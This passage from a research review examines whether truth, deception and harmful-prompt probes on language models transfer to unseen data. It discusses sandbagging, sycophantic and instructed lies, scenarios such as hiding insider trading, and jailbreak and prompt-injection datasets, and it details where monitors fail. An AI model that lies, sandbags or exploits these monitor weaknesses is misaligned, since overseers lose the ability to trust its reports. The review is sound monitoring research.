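If p is longer than g, the gap is negative and the probe does worse than chance. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves g.

The method in *Truth is Universal* estimates both directions from simple labelled statements. According to the first author's summary, it was 94% accurate on simple statements. On text that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote in 52 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, it detected lies with 95% accuracy (± 2 points), compared with 79% (± 8) for logistic regression and 73% (± 12) for CCS. A reader asked whether g might be a mixture of other features, so that some further change, such as switching to French, would break it. The reply was that nobody can rule this out without testing many more changes.

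### How much depends on the model

The length of g relative to p might differ between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
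| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker models lacking a consistent truth direction, rather than to the probes. The trend supports this conclusion, as do Marks and Tegmark's results, where probes on larger models also transferred better. But an AUROC threshold of 0.5 is very low, since a probe that scored 0.51 would pass and be useless. The test is also mild, because the negated statements concern the same facts as the training statements.

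The layer may matter as well as the model. In Llama-2-13B's early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and finally they align. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three late layers of LLaMA-30b's 60 (the 52nd, the 56th and the last), while Bao and colleagues picked a layer somewhat before the middle of each model. So LLaMA-30b's failure could be partly due to the choice of layer.

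### New datasets and questions

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with other kinds of text. The probes did better than chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on MMLU than the statement probes did, so the statement probes' limited performance there wasn't due to a lack of exam questions in their training data.

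In one practical test, the probe filtered the model's own answers to trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which makes it useful as a filter but far from a reliable lie detector.

A much broader 2024 comparison tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe's score was its accuracy on the other datasets as a share of the accuracy that direct training on them could achieve. Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of that accuracy. The best probe, a difference-in-means probe trained on questions about classifying encyclopedia entries, recovered 93% on average.

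These percentages make the probes seem to transfer better than they do. If direct training gets 90% on questions with two possible answers, random guessing recovers 56% of that accuracy. For most datasets, the comparison also tested only whether the right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question, so the probe didn't need a threshold. The datasets also fell into clusters by the paper they came from. Datasets from one paper share a prompt format, so a probe can transfer well within a cluster without being general.

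### New conversation formats

None of these tests showed what happens when the false statement isn't at the end of the text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, with an assistant making the statement. They then made a longer version of each by adding small talk at the end. They held out the topic and the format together. For example, they might train a probe on one format without the city statements, then test it on city statements in another format.

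On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B, probes transferred well to short conversations that ended on the true or false statement, but very poorly to longer ones. The method from *Truth is Universal* also failed on the longer ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspect that the activations at the last token, which the probe reads, retain little information about a lie that came several sentences earlier.

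To test this, they ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to look for lies in it, and transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less, so some of the benefit came just from making all the prompts end the same way.

Even the good results apply only to the direction, not to a working monitor. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, including those in the test set. This removes the shifts between groups that make a fixed threshold fail, but a monitor checking a single new conversation has no group average to subtract. The assistant's lines were also written in advance, so the models weren't lying in any meaningful sense.

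### New kinds of truth and lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, went furthest in varying what "true" means. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and their datasets covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as the fact that a triangle has three sides;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises;
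- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong.

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed. Then they asked again, with a short biography of a user who has relevant credentials and prefers a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time, they counted it as a lie. The matching honest example used the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

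For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and added a user instruction to play a dishonest person before each one. False statements then follow the instruction and true ones go against it, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
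| The five kinds of truth, one at a time | Sycophantic or inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

Older probes, including Apollo Research's deception probe, also failed on both sets of lies. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type by their scores across the five kinds of truth. That may have raised those scores a little, but the gap between 0.99 for transfer among the five and 0.55 for the lies is far too large for tuning to explain.

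The inverted lies are an odd test because the label changes meaning, with true statements counted as lies. A probe that detected literal falsehood perfectly would rank this dataset backwards and get an AUROC of 0, while a perfect probe for going against the user's expectations would get 1. The truth probes got about 0.55, so they tracked neither under this prompt. A probe trained on the inverted labels learns partly that true statements are lies, so it scores well below chance on ordinary truth. A deployed lie detector would have to handle role-play like this, but it's debatable whether a true statement from someone told to lie is a lie.

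The failure on sycophancy is more worrying, though its labels are also open to dispute. Disagreement from a user with a doctorate is some evidence that the model's first answer was wrong. The model gave in more often when it was less confident and when its first answer was wrong, so in some cases it may have changed its mind instead of lying. Ying and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping either only confident answers or only answers that were originally correct, and the results were similar. Sycophancy also looked more like the other kinds of untruth in base models than after they were trained as chat assistants.

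### Comparing probe directions

If two domains share a truth direction, probes trained on them should point the same way. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Ying and colleagues weighted it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

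The weighting matters because activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most. Suppose activations have only two entries, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 100 and 1. The probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10) then have a weighted cosine of +0.98, although their ordinary cosine of −0.98 makes them look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is the better guide because both probes get nearly all of their score from the first entry and so rank examples almost identically.

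In a linear fit across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On five kinds of simulated data, R² was at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.55 for the ordinary one. An earlier study by Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary cosine and found that truth directions were nearly perpendicular across tasks. Some of that apparent separation may have been noise from directions in which the activations barely vary.

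Ying and colleagues leave it to future work to explain the fit theoretically, but much of the explanation follows from the formula. w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and w_AᵀΣw_A is the variance of the first probe's scores. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores. The probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so a probe that agrees with it will be almost perfect too. A probe whose scores are unrelated to those of the test-domain probe will be near chance, and one that gives opposite scores will be near 0.

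This makes an R² of 0.98 less remarkable. It also means the measure can't predict how a probe will do on a new domain, because it needs a second probe trained on labelled examples from that domain. Anyone with those examples could test the first probe on them directly.

### Does failed transfer mean there is no general direction?

Ying and colleagues mainly argue that people have misinterpreted failed transfer. When a probe trained on one domain fails on another, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe missed. They propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one.

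The logical point is right, and negation is an example. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail badly on negated ones, even though g works for both. Training on both forms finds g, which also works on topics that weren't in the training data.

There is also some reason to expect a general truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In such data, whether the text so far is true helps predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and, much later, came to separate true from false linearly. It remains an open question whether this produces one direction for many kinds of fact.

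The evidence for a general direction that covers sycophancy is much weaker. It rests mainly on the probe trained on all domains together, which does well on every one of them. But that probe was tested on a random split of the pooled domains, with no domain held out. As in the earlier example of perpendicular truth directions, a probe can work on every domain it was trained on even if the domains share no direction, and in that case there is no particular reason to expect it to work on a new one.

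Ying and colleagues went further by removing the joint direction from the activations, training a new joint probe on what was left, and repeating this. They found five perpendicular directions that each worked fairly well on all the domains. This doesn't settle the matter either, because if every domain has several directions of its own, one can add them up in several perpendicular ways. Each domain did have several, since the researchers found four more in each after removing the shared ones.

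In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the information that linearly predicts one kind of truth, then retrained the probes on the other kinds. The retrained probes still worked in their own domains, but now transferred to some domains and failed on others. This is decent evidence that particular groups of domains share directions. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model to all the transfer results, it mostly used directions shared by three to six domains, rather than one shared by all. They conclude that some transfer fails because different groups of domains share different directions, and not just because the training data lacked variety. This doesn't fit well with their main claim that transfer fails because the probe missed a general direction.

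Steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B are also weak evidence against a single direction. Pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions made the model slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific ones. A monitor could still use such a sum on the domains it was built from, but on new domains the difference between a sum and a truly shared direction is crucial.

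A fairer test would train a probe on every domain except sycophancy and check whether it detects sycophantic lies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about ordinary factual correctness in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unseen ones, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks. There is therefore a fairly good case that large models have a broadly shared direction for factual correctness. For sycophantic lies, no result so far shows whether the probes missed such a direction or none exists.

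### An argument from Tarski

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that a perfect truth probe is impossible in principle. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can completely define its own truth. Consider the sentence "The probe scores this sentence as false". The probe is wrong either way, because the sentence is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true. The argument applies to any fixed probe, linear or not, that the language can describe.

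Allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps only a little. "This sentence is not true" can then have a truth value x that satisfies x = 1 − x, so x is ½. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" brings the paradox back. Jansma also tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B that was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences. The scores for the paradoxical sentences varied widely, while "This sentence is written in English", which also refers to itself, scored correctly.

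The argument is sound, but it rules out very little. A probe that was wrong only about sentences describing its own output would still be an excellent monitor. The failures on negation and sycophancy involve sentences with ordinary truth values, so Tarski's result doesn't apply to them. Moreover, a lie detector only has to detect what the model believes, not what is true. A probe could correctly classify the paradoxical sentence as one the model believes. The sentence would then be false and the model mistaken, which is not a contradiction.

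## Deception probes on unseen kinds of lie

Developers can train a deception probe only on kinds of lie that they have thought of or managed to provoke, but they want it to catch other kinds too. The first prominent test, in 2025, gave very good results. Most later tests have gone much worse, and it's often hard to tell whether the probe failed or the examples weren't really lies.

### Apollo Research's probes

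Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two simple datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contains responses to role-play scenarios.

In the first recipe, as Cooney and colleagues describe it, each factual statement follows a prompt that calls for either honesty or deception. The researchers cut off the statement's last five words and train the probe on the last five tokens that remain. The statement's wording doesn't depend on the instruction, so the probe has to detect the instruction's effect on the activations. The probe scores a new response by averaging over the response's tokens.

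Apollo tested the probes on three datasets. In the first, the model plays a trading bot that trades on inside information and then hides this from its manager. In the second, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately gives wrong answers on a test of its abilities. The third is role-play. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

The scenarios, the format and the reasons for lying in the tests were all new to the probe trained on contrasting instructions. Apollo also set the threshold without using the test data, choosing it to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions unrelated to deception. But role-play wasn't new to the probe trained on role-play, and every test used the same model. There were also only three test datasets. By the counting argument used earlier for 17 datasets, passing all three is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% on new datasets.

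The threshold was wrong because of how the code calculated it. A response's score is an average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages on ordinary responses. According to Cooney and colleagues, the released code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the responses. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each and two have five high-scoring tokens each. The two high-scoring responses are 2% of the responses but contain only 0.05% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is a low score, and both responses are flagged for exceeding it.

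As a result, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop implies that the original threshold was too low and that the real false-positive rate was above 1%. The AUROCs are unaffected.

Cooney and colleagues also trained Apollo's probe separately on 31 newer and older models. They tested it on answers to trivia questions under 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84, where balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The researchers had chosen the layer and type of classifier using similar prompts, so this wasn't a pure holdout. The probe did much worse when they instructed Qwen 3.5 27B to deny knowing the user's gender. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing, and its AUROC was 0.68. It did similarly poorly on models they trained to keep such secrets.

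### Transfer among Apollo's three datasets

In August 2026, a researcher used Apollo's three datasets to build a transfer matrix for five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher trained each probe on one dataset and scored it on the other two, which gives six transfer tests per model and 30 in total. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets.

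The worst results came from the five tests of probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests average about 0.52, so transfer was generally close to chance.

An AUROC of 0.157 means that the honest response gets the higher score in about 84% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive response. This is worse than random scoring for reviewers who start with the highest scores, because it steers them away from the lies. They will mostly examine honest responses, and they may take a deceptive response's low score as reassurance.

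Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC on sandbagging to between 0.73 and 0.84, but the same probe would then rank role-play backwards. An operator would have to know which kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse the scores, and would need labelled examples of any new kind to make that decision.

These results don't contradict Apollo's, because they come from much smaller models. Llama-3.3-70B had also written all the responses, so the small models were processing another model's lies. A model with a billion parameters may not have learned the right answers to the sandbagging questions, in which case a wrong answer doesn't conflict with anything it has learned.

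The formats also differed: the role-play responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the same researcher averaged activations over only the last four tokens of each response, in both training and testing. The AUROC for probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging rose from 0.221 to 0.577. The reversal therefore depended heavily on which tokens the probe used, and doesn't show that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

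The high scores within datasets may be misleading too. Probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 on sandbagging, even for the smallest model. But most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous subjects, and most of the honest ones were to ordinary exam questions. Predicting deception only from which collection a question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could do very well on a random split of this dataset by detecting hazardous subjects.

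### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, covers more kinds of lie and uses text written by the models under test. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when under no pressure to lie.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 20 of 80, with one they trained the same way, on contrasting instructions, at layer 40. The table gives both probes' AUROCs on five of the datasets.

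| Dataset | The lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A false claim about the model itself, meant to convince the user | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | A false statement of fact, made on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Hiding the use of inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
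| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Both probes do well when the model lies because it was told to, as in their training data. On the other datasets, the results depend greatly on the layer. Moving to layer 40 corrects the reversed ranking on the knowledge reports but creates one on insider trading. Because the best layer differs between datasets, nobody could have used these scores to choose the right layer for a new kind of lie.

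The score of 0.94 on knowledge reports is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest responses. The rule "a response that denies knowledge is a lie" gets an AUROC of 0.92 without using any activations, and the opposite rule would get 0.08. So any feature that separates denials from confident claims will rank this dataset either very well or almost backwards, even if it has nothing to do with lying. Al Zami and colleagues also tried 1,000 random directions at layer 40, and 2.5% of them scored above 0.926.

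To control for wording, they kept only the responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the layer-40 probe's AUROC was 0.78, somewhat above the 97.5th percentile for random directions, which was 0.73. The probe may have detected a real signal, but the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so it could still have been using the subject of the questions.

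The layer-40 probe flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, even on the full dataset, where it ranked them well. As with Apollo's probe, the threshold flags 1% of responses to ordinary instructions. Responses to hazardous questions evidently score in a different range.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a transfer matrix at layer 40, with these five datasets and the contrasting instructions as a sixth. The average AUROC was 0.983 within a dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5. The transfer average is much better than the small models got on Apollo's data, which might be due to the larger model, the use of its own text or the choice of datasets. In a LODO test, training on the other five datasets together raised the average to 0.850. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the knowledge reports, and leaving them out gives an average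 of 0.915.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, instead trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from another source, and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14 on the knowledge reports, depending on the layer. Probes trained on part of that dataset reached about 0.95, so the failure wasn't due to information missing from the model's internals. Training on a mixture of the three kinds of lie wasn't the best choice for any dataset.

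Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is the reverse of its representation of a false denial of knowledge. The wording of the denials is a simpler explanation, since a probe trained mostly on confident falsehoods could easily learn to treat "I do not know" as honest.

Their results also show that a fixed threshold can fail badly on other kinds of lie. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe at the later layer caught 99% of lies in the convincing game and none in the knowledge reports. On harm-pressure choice it caught 76%, but its AUROC was 0.31, so it must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

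Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful, particularly for harm-pressure choice. The dataset counts an answer as a lie if the model picks a wrong option after getting the question right under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues had a model without refusal training check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. That model makes mistakes too, but if the answer key is wrong or disputed for a third of the "lies", even a perfect lie detector would get a mediocre score. This may be why probes trained on the dataset itself reached only 0.75 to 0.82 in Moustafa and colleagues' test.

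### Text the model did not write

Most of these tests change the kind of lie and the source of the text together. Kirch and colleagues separated these changes in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026), which covers eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and sandbagging. They compared probes trained on text from the probed model with probes trained on off-policy text, and tested both on data from a different domain.

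Probes often did worse when trained on off-policy data, though how much worse varied a lot between behaviours. Changing the domain hurt performance more, and of the eight behaviours, deception had the largest resulting drop in AUROC. Kirch and colleagues therefore recommend training on off-policy text from the right domain rather than on-policy text from the wrong one, if those are the only options. They also predict that deception and sandbagging probes trained on off-policy text may fail on a model's own lies.

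A result from Al Zami and colleagues partly fits this. They trained a probe on 3,285 of Llama-3.3-70B's own lies and honest answers, from a collection by the UK AI Security Institute. It averaged 0.878 on the five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for the probe trained on contrasting instructions. The two training sets also differ in size and content, so the gain may not come from using the model's own text.

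If off-policy text were the main problem, collecting on-policy lies would largely solve it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, using 12 settings that push a model into lying. In one, a chess program learns that it will be shut down if it plays too well. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then picks a wrong answer because it is starred and gives a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the star.

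They trained detectors on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. On kinds included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the kinds left out, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without any training. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Al Zami and colleagues, by contrast, did see a gain from training on five datasets together.

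When a detector transferred to a new setting, that setting resembled the one it was trained on. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw ASCII art also worked on the chess setting, and in both the model pretends to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues' detectors were Gemma-3 models fine-tuned to give a one-letter answer to questions such as "Did you lie?", not probes. Fine-tuning changes the model and can draw on all of its layers. Linear probes are much more limited, so they might pick up fewer shortcuts or miss signals that a fine-tuned model can find. The detectors' scores therefore don't carry over to probes, but the lesson about data still applies, because a probe trained on these examples would have access to the same surface features. The experiment also shows that on-policy lies aren't enough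 to make a detector general.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure:

- The model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In the star setting, whatever writes the explanation may have no information about the effect of the star. The model is then making up a reason, not hiding one.
- Some of the lies may be reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch to the user's view because of how the question is framed, with no aim of misleading anyone.
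- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may, for as long as it plays the role, hold different beliefs about a product recall.

The first explanation applies less to probes, since a probe doesn't need the model to report on itself. A probe on the token where the model chose its answer might detect the star's influence even if the model's later explanation contains no trace of it. The other two explanations apply equally to probes, because they concern whether the examples are lies at all.

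The labels were a serious problem. Hopkins and colleagues first relied on signs such as whether the model's answer changed after a hint about the user's opinion, but answers also change at random, so they counted some random changes as lies. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each example, and about 25% changed. GPT-5 agreed with a human on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the kind of lie, but the human had labelled only five or ten examples of each kind.

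Consistent errors in the labels could explain the gap. If the labels for sycophancy actually record agreement with the user, a detector can score well on sycophancy by learning to spot agreement, which won't help it detect sandbagging. Random errors can't easily explain the gap, because they would also have lowered the score on familiar kinds of lie, which was 0.95.

### Is deception one property?

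Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system says or does something because it will cause a false belief, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum playing dead doesn't count, even though it fools predators.

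Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether an animal or a model is trying to deceive. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could check whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues want similar experiments on language models, with small changes to the situation that should affect a model's behaviour only if it is trying to cause a belief.

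Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Given a scenario in which a guard lies to the president about a security breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions about the guard's posture between the lines of dialogue. It seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, and writing lies for a character isn't lying. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, since its prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

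Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave it a role from the MASK honesty benchmark, it nearly always stopped role-playing if asked. Gemini seems to have believed the first prompt and only acted out the second, but a simple labelling rule would count both responses as lies.

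Liars' Bench avoids some of this by targeting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever the motive. This target is clearer and covers many of the lies people worry about. But it still requires knowing what the model believes in that context, and it leaves out deception by omission.

Even with perfect labels, a single probe can detect different kinds of deception only if they have something in common in the activations. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds to use separate mechanisms. They compare this with a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature for it because each move comes from a separate search.

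*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. It reports that a probe transfers between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game, and from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. The cross-language result held when prompt lengths were matched, but a similar check across model families gave mixed results. However, the model is told to deceive in both the role-play and the game, so the first result shows transfer between two ways of eliciting an instructed lie. This fits the Liars' Bench results, where probes trained on instructions did well on other instructed lies.

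*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) argues for using separate probes for different kinds of deception because deception is varied. That could work for known kinds, but it doesn't address kinds that nobody has thought to train on.

### What a failed transfer shows

Anyone trying to improve a probe needs to know why it missed a lie, because different causes require different fixes.

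| Possible cause | A way to check |
|---|---|
| The information isn't in the activations | Train a second probe on the new kind of lie |
| The probe uses the wrong layer or tokens | Retrain it on the original data at other layers and tokens |
| The probe relies on wording or subject | Test lies and honest answers that share both |
| The labels are wrong | Review them without looking at the probe's scores |
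| The kinds of lie share no direction | Train on many other kinds and hold out the new one |

The knowledge reports are the best-studied case. A second probe works on them, so the activations contain something that predicts the label. Changing the layer can turn a reversed ranking into a good one, but the wording of the answers explains most of the good ranking. Therefore, neither the initial failure nor the later success is much evidence of how the model represents deception.

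The last check in the table is the hardest to interpret. Success on a new kind of lie is good evidence of a shared signal, provided that shortcuts can't explain it. Failure could mean that no such signal exists, or only that the training data lacked variety, as with truth probes trained without negated statements. Training on more kinds of deception helped Al Zami and colleagues' probes but not Hopkins and colleagues' detectors, so it's still unclear whether more varied training data helps deception probes generalize.

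A convincing test would need several kinds of deception in which the model's beliefs and motives are well established, along with honest examples that match the lies in wording and subject. Liars' Bench only partly meets the first requirement, and the exact-wording comparison covers only one kind of lie. Until such data exist, the failures are strong evidence against relying on these probes for new kinds of lie, but weak evidence that no general deception probe is possible.

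## Harmful-prompt and refusal probes on unseen datasets

Harmful requests are easier to label than lies and appear in many public datasets, so tests of harmful-prompt probes can be much larger than tests of deception probes. Harmful-prompt probes also do much worse on unseen datasets, and researchers still don't know exactly why. Refusal probes have had far fewer tests.

### Results by model and dataset

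Fomin ran LODO on four models. Pooled AUROC was lower under LODO than under random cross-validation, by 8.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B (0.912 instead of 0.996), 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models scored between 0.996 and 0.999 under cross-validation, so those scores could not have been used to predict that the Qwen probes would transfer so much worse.

Individual results vary very widely around the average. The table shows accuracy on some of the held-out datasets at a cut-off of 0.5, using each model's final layer. Of the first seven datasets, six contain only attacks and BIPIA is 95% attacks. The last two are entirely harmless.

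| Held-out dataset | Contents | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% | 77.5% |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 42.1% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 94.6% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | 98.5% |
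| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in the output of software tools | 98.9% | 64.8% |
| Enron | Office emails | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 99.6% | 99.8% |

HarmBench and AdvBench both contain direct harmful requests, yet the smaller model's probe caught 43% of one and 91% of the other. Results on one model also don't reliably predict results on another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, but the corresponding probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

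Some of these misses are due to the threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones. A similar probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, which is still far from good but better than a recall of 43% suggests.

Six datasets come with official test sets, so probes trained without a dataset can be compared with probes trained on it. When the dataset was left out of training, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, and from 99.5% to 79.4% on Mosscap. On Deepset, another mixture, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.7%. Even a probe trained on Deepset does little better, so poor transfer explains little of Deepset's low LODO score.

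### Are single-class datasets to blame?

Eleven of the 17 datasets have only one label, but the drop isn't confined to them. On five of the mixed-class datasets, Fomin found that accuracy was 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

Including BIPIA, the sixth mixed-class dataset, raises the reported drop to 41.1 points, which doesn't fit the probe in the table. If larger datasets count for more, a drop that large would require accuracy below 10% on BIPIA, but the table shows 63.1%. Fomin measured accuracies that low at earlier layers, so the calculation may have used one of those. The 12.5-point drop is more believable, since the main probe's drop averages about 15 points on the four mixed-class datasets with official test sets.

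The mixed-class result still doesn't fully answer the objection, because the single-class datasets were in the training data. A probe could have learned a shortcut from them and misapplied it to a mixed dataset. Repeating LODO with only the mixed-class datasets would test this directly.

### The search for shortcuts

A probe can exploit a prompt's source only if the activations contain information about it. To test this, Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations from the final layer and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active per token, and researchers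 hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

So the shortcut is available, but this doesn't show that the probe uses it. The next step was to look for features whose importance depends on a single dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

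Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, about 1.9 in most of the holdouts, and 0.06 when the Jayavibhav dataset is left out. Retention is based on the worst holdout, so this feature's retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. Fomin found a feature with this retention when Jayavibhav was left out. A retention near 1 means no single dataset accounts for the feature's weight, and a negative retention means the weight changes sign when a dataset is left out.

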